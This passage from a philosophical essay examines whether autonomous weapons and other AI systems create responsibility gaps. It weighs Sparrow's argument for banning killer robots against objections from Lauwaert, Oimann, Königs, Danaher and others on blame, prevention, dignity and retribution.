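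This is less than Oimann claims with Lauwaert, since in their joint chapter the commander is responsible for the harm itself. But the idea of a leftover share is questionable, because it assumes a fixed amount of responsibility that must all be assigned to someone. Oimann rejects that assumption when discussing the problem of many hands. If she is right, the machine's inability to take a share need not leave any responsibility unassigned.

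These disputes partly reflect an older one about what responsibility is. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), Oimann and Tollon go back to a 1962 paper by the philosopher Peter Strawson. Before him, philosophers commonly assumed that facts about people, such as their abilities, determine whether they are responsible, and that we should blame them accordingly. Many readers take Strawson to have reversed this by arguing that our practices of resentment and blame determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon find that Sparrow and others who believe in the gap start from facts such as control and knowledge, and they found no one who believes in it and starts from our practices. They take no position on whether gaps exist.

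Lauwaert and Oimann use both approaches. They list conditions that a person must meet, but they also appeal to how we already blame people like the driver with epilepsy. If our practices are only evidence of who is responsible, critics can reply that people often blame the wrong person. If our practices determine who is responsible, critics can point to the many studies, cited by Oimann and Tollon, in which people were willing to blame robots.

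## Would a responsibility gap be a moral problem?

Even if Lauwaert is wrong about control, and an autonomous weapon could kill a civilian without anyone being to blame, Sparrow's argument for a ban still depends on his first premise, that using a weapon in war is permissible only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the wrongful deaths it causes. Lauwaert rejects this premise too, and the 2025 chapter extends the objection to all autonomous systems.

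### Does a just war need someone to blame?

In 2021, Lauwaert distinguished two readings of the premise. The descriptive reading is that armies only do things for which someone can be responsible, which Lauwaert thinks conflicts with military theory and practice. The normative reading is that armies should only do such things, which Lauwaert also rejects.

Sparrow's claim is about what armies should do, so the objection to the descriptive reading does little to weaken it. If armies often kill people without anyone being held responsible, he can still say that they are acting wrongly.

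Sparrow presents the norm both as one of the rules of war and as something those rules presuppose. For example, he thinks the rule that soldiers must distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets presupposes that we can say who is responsible for an attack that breaks it.

Königs (2022) disagrees in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. An attack on civilians breaks the rule against attacking civilians whether or not anyone is to blame, and a weapon that attacks only soldiers complies with that rule. The same is true of the rules that harm to civilians must be proportionate to the military advantage and that armies must use the least harmful means feasible.

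Sparrow could reply that rules are supposed to guide people, and that there is nobody to guide once a machine picks the targets. But somebody still decides whether to send the machine, and the rules can guide that person. A separate rule of war requiring that someone be responsible needs its own justification, and Sparrow's main one is respect for the enemy.

### Prevention

Lauwaert and Oimann begin by asking why people hold each other responsible at all. One purpose is to stop wrongdoing from happening again, which is why we punish bank robbers and drivers who ignore red lights. But people can also learn from an explanation or a good example, and with AI a technical repair may be enough.

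Suppose a hiring algorithm ignores every cover letter written by a woman. If a programmer finds the fault and fixes it, the algorithm will not do this again, even if no one is eligible for punishment. Lauwaert and Oimann admit that the system may have too many layers for the programmer to find the fault, but punishing the programmer wouldn't help find it either.

A more serious problem is that the repair comes too late for the women who have already missed out on a job. We also want people to take care beforehand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, worry that people who can legitimately avoid blame will have less reason to work for safety, pay attention or improve their skills.

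Königs has a good answer to this. Negligent people are to blame even if they could not control the machine, so gaps occur only when everyone took proper care. People who want to avoid blame therefore still have a reason to be careful.

His answer also shows a limit of the hiring example. The example shows that a company can prevent a repeat without punishing anyone for the first failure, but not that prevention would work as well if nobody could ever be to blame. After the first failure, the company knows what can go wrong. If it leaves the algorithm alone and more women lose out, it can no longer say that it didn't know, and somebody will be to blame. That threat may be one reason the programmer makes the repair.

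Companies also have incentives other than blame. A company that ignores half its applicants will miss good ones. Courts could also make companies pay for harm without proof of fault, which Danaher suggests in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) as one way to ensure that victims are compensated. Such liability would give even a careful company a reason to look for further improvements.

Königs concedes that it is hard to say how much care is enough when a technology is new and unpredictable. His argument also concerns the blame people deserve, but their behaviour depends on the blame they expect. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), which reports an experiment that used punishment as a measure of blame, suggests that people may be able to evade punishment by leaving a decision to a machine. If negligent managers can do this, they have less reason to be careful, even though they deserve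 the blame and so there is no responsibility gap.

### Dignity

The other purpose of blame that Lauwaert and Oimann discuss is symbolic. Every human being has moral standing, and an employer who ridicules an applicant in a job interview denies the applicant's. Punishing the employer makes clear that this was wrong and so affirms the applicant's dignity.

But they think there are other ways to affirm it. If an autonomous weapon kills a soldier and nobody is responsible, a funeral can still show that the soldier's life had value. In 2021, Lauwaert considered the objection that this only moves the problem, because somebody has to be responsible for the funeral. He replied that the soldier's own army could be responsible for the funeral, and that this wouldn't mean that anyone is responsible for the killing.

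This doesn't meet Sparrow's demand, which is about what an army owes its enemies. Soldiers who bury a comrade show that they valued him, but we learn nothing from this about the people who sent the weapon. Königs has better examples. A government could put up monuments to the people its autonomous weapons have killed, and the commanders could occasionally observe a minute of silence.

A funeral also doesn't do what Lauwaert and Oimann say punishment does. We hold funerals even for people who die peacefully at ninety, so a funeral can show that the dead person mattered, but not that anyone should have acted differently. The applicant in their example presumably wants someone to acknowledge that the employer did wrong, and praising her qualities would be a poor substitute.

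They could reply that in a true gap there may be no wrong to acknowledge. A drone cannot despise anyone, so it does not deny its victims' standing the way the employer did. I find this plausible if everyone who built and used the drone behaved properly.

But for Sparrow, the disrespect lies in the decision to use such a weapon, which a funeral afterwards does not change. He argues that when an army lays mines, nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed, and that using them implies this does not matter.

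Sparrow later accepted in *Robots and respect* (2016) that whether the decision is disrespectful depends partly on convention. The argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool people use to kill, using it is disrespectful only because of what our society takes such weapons to express. Sparrow thinks this is still enough to justify a prohibition. Königs thinks that we could change the convention, and that sending a respectful message matters much less than saving even one life. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, respect for civilians might require armies to use them.

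Sparrow asks that someone should "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible", which suggests that accepting responsibility could show respect even if there is no culprit. An officer who had agreed in advance to answer for the weapon, as Champagne and Tonkens propose, could apologise to the family. She might not deserve punishment, but it isn't obvious that respect for the dead requires punishing anyone.

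Lauwaert and Oimann conclude only that prevention and respect are not sufficient reasons to call a gap a "moral tragedy", and there may be other reasons. They do not say that a gap would never matter, or that blaming people is pointless.

### When people want someone to punish

One reason a responsibility gap might be a moral problem is what Danaher calls the *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish a culprit but nobody deserves it. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's norms even when they lose something by doing so, and they tend to punish more blameworthy offenders more severely. As robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish, and often neither the robots nor their makers will be suitable targets.

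Danaher thinks only people who intended the harm, or were reckless or grossly negligent, deserve this kind of punishment. The gap he describes can therefore occur when a manufacturer was slightly careless, whereas for Königs any negligence rules out a responsibility gap.

A strict believer in retribution has no reason to object to the retribution gap, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher is more worried about the gap's consequences. Frustrated people might punish programmers who did nothing seriously wrong, and companies might design robots to attract blame that the companies deserve. If the courts cannot find anyone to punish, people may lose trust in the law and take revenge themselves.

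People's wishes about punishing AI seem inconsistent. *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) reports that participants wanted to punish AI systems and robots for legal offences, although they thought this would achieve neither deterrence nor retribution. They were also unwilling to give the machines the assets or physical independence that legal punishment would require.

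Königs finds it odd to wish that more people were blameworthy just so that others could satisfy their desire to blame. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* also questions inferring what is right from what people want. But punishing a scapegoat is unjust even if the desire behind it is misguided, so these objections don't remove Danaher's worry about scapegoating.

The worry also affects Lauwaert's argument against the gap. Lauwaert and Oimann call the user "the most obvious culprit" when an autonomous system does harm. If they are wrong, following their advice would mean blaming people who don't deserve it. Their fallback position, that we can sometimes manage without blaming anyone, would then be safer to follow.

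Danaher does not think robots are a bad thing, and he later defended some gaps in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). Champagne (2025) is more worried about gaps in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*. He argues against Königs that autonomous robots decide like adults but cannot feel the consequences as adults do, and that most people would want to avoid this combination. This explains why punishing the robot is pointless, but Königs could still ask why the combination is so bad if the people around the robot have good reasons to be careful.

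### Explanations and duties

Lauwaert and Oimann's gap concerns only blame and punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a *culpability gap* and distinguish it from three other gaps that AI can cause or make worse:

- A *moral accountability gap* occurs when people cannot explain their decisions to each other. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an AI system.
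- A *public accountability gap* occurs when citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies. Some American states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and when it went wrong, the contractors could not or would not say why.
- An *active responsibility gap* occurs when people who make or use AI are unaware of their duties, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them. The manager of an IT company may sincerely believe that protecting people's privacy from her products is not her job.

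The hiring algorithm could involve several of these. The women whose letters it ignored may care less about punishing someone than about learning why they didn't get an interview, and a programmer can repair the fault without telling them anything. The repair also depends on someone noticing the fault and seeing it as their job to fix. Engineers may have heavier duties with autonomous systems, but they may not know about those duties or carry them out.

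Even so, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI with bridges, which sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this, and they think it can accept similar failures of AI if the risks are as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that we have standards of reasonable care for bridges, while lawyers are still debating whether we can set them for AI. Until we have such standards, it will be hard to tell an acceptable gap from negligence.

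### What follows for a ban

Lauwaert objects to Sparrow's argument, but he thinks there are other good reasons to ban killer robots. In 2021 he named one he found compelling, which is that they are not good enough at telling civilians from combatants. He also pointed out that having someone to blame does not make an act permissible, just as a murder is no less wrong when we know who did it.

Lauwaert advised against using the responsibility gap as an argument for a ban, and thought the argument should carry no weight. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 chapter, which allows that a gap might sometimes be a problem. If two weapons were equally accurate, but only one left families with nobody to hold responsible for a death, that would be some reason to choose the other.

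The objection about civilians also supports a less permanent ban than Sparrow's argument does. It would weaken if the weapons got better at recognising civilians, and it has little force where there are hardly any civilians, such as deep under the sea. Sparrow's argument, if sound, would apply however accurate the weapons became.

For now, a weapon's poor accuracy makes it easier to find someone to blame, since a commander who knows about it and still sends the weapon into a town is reckless.
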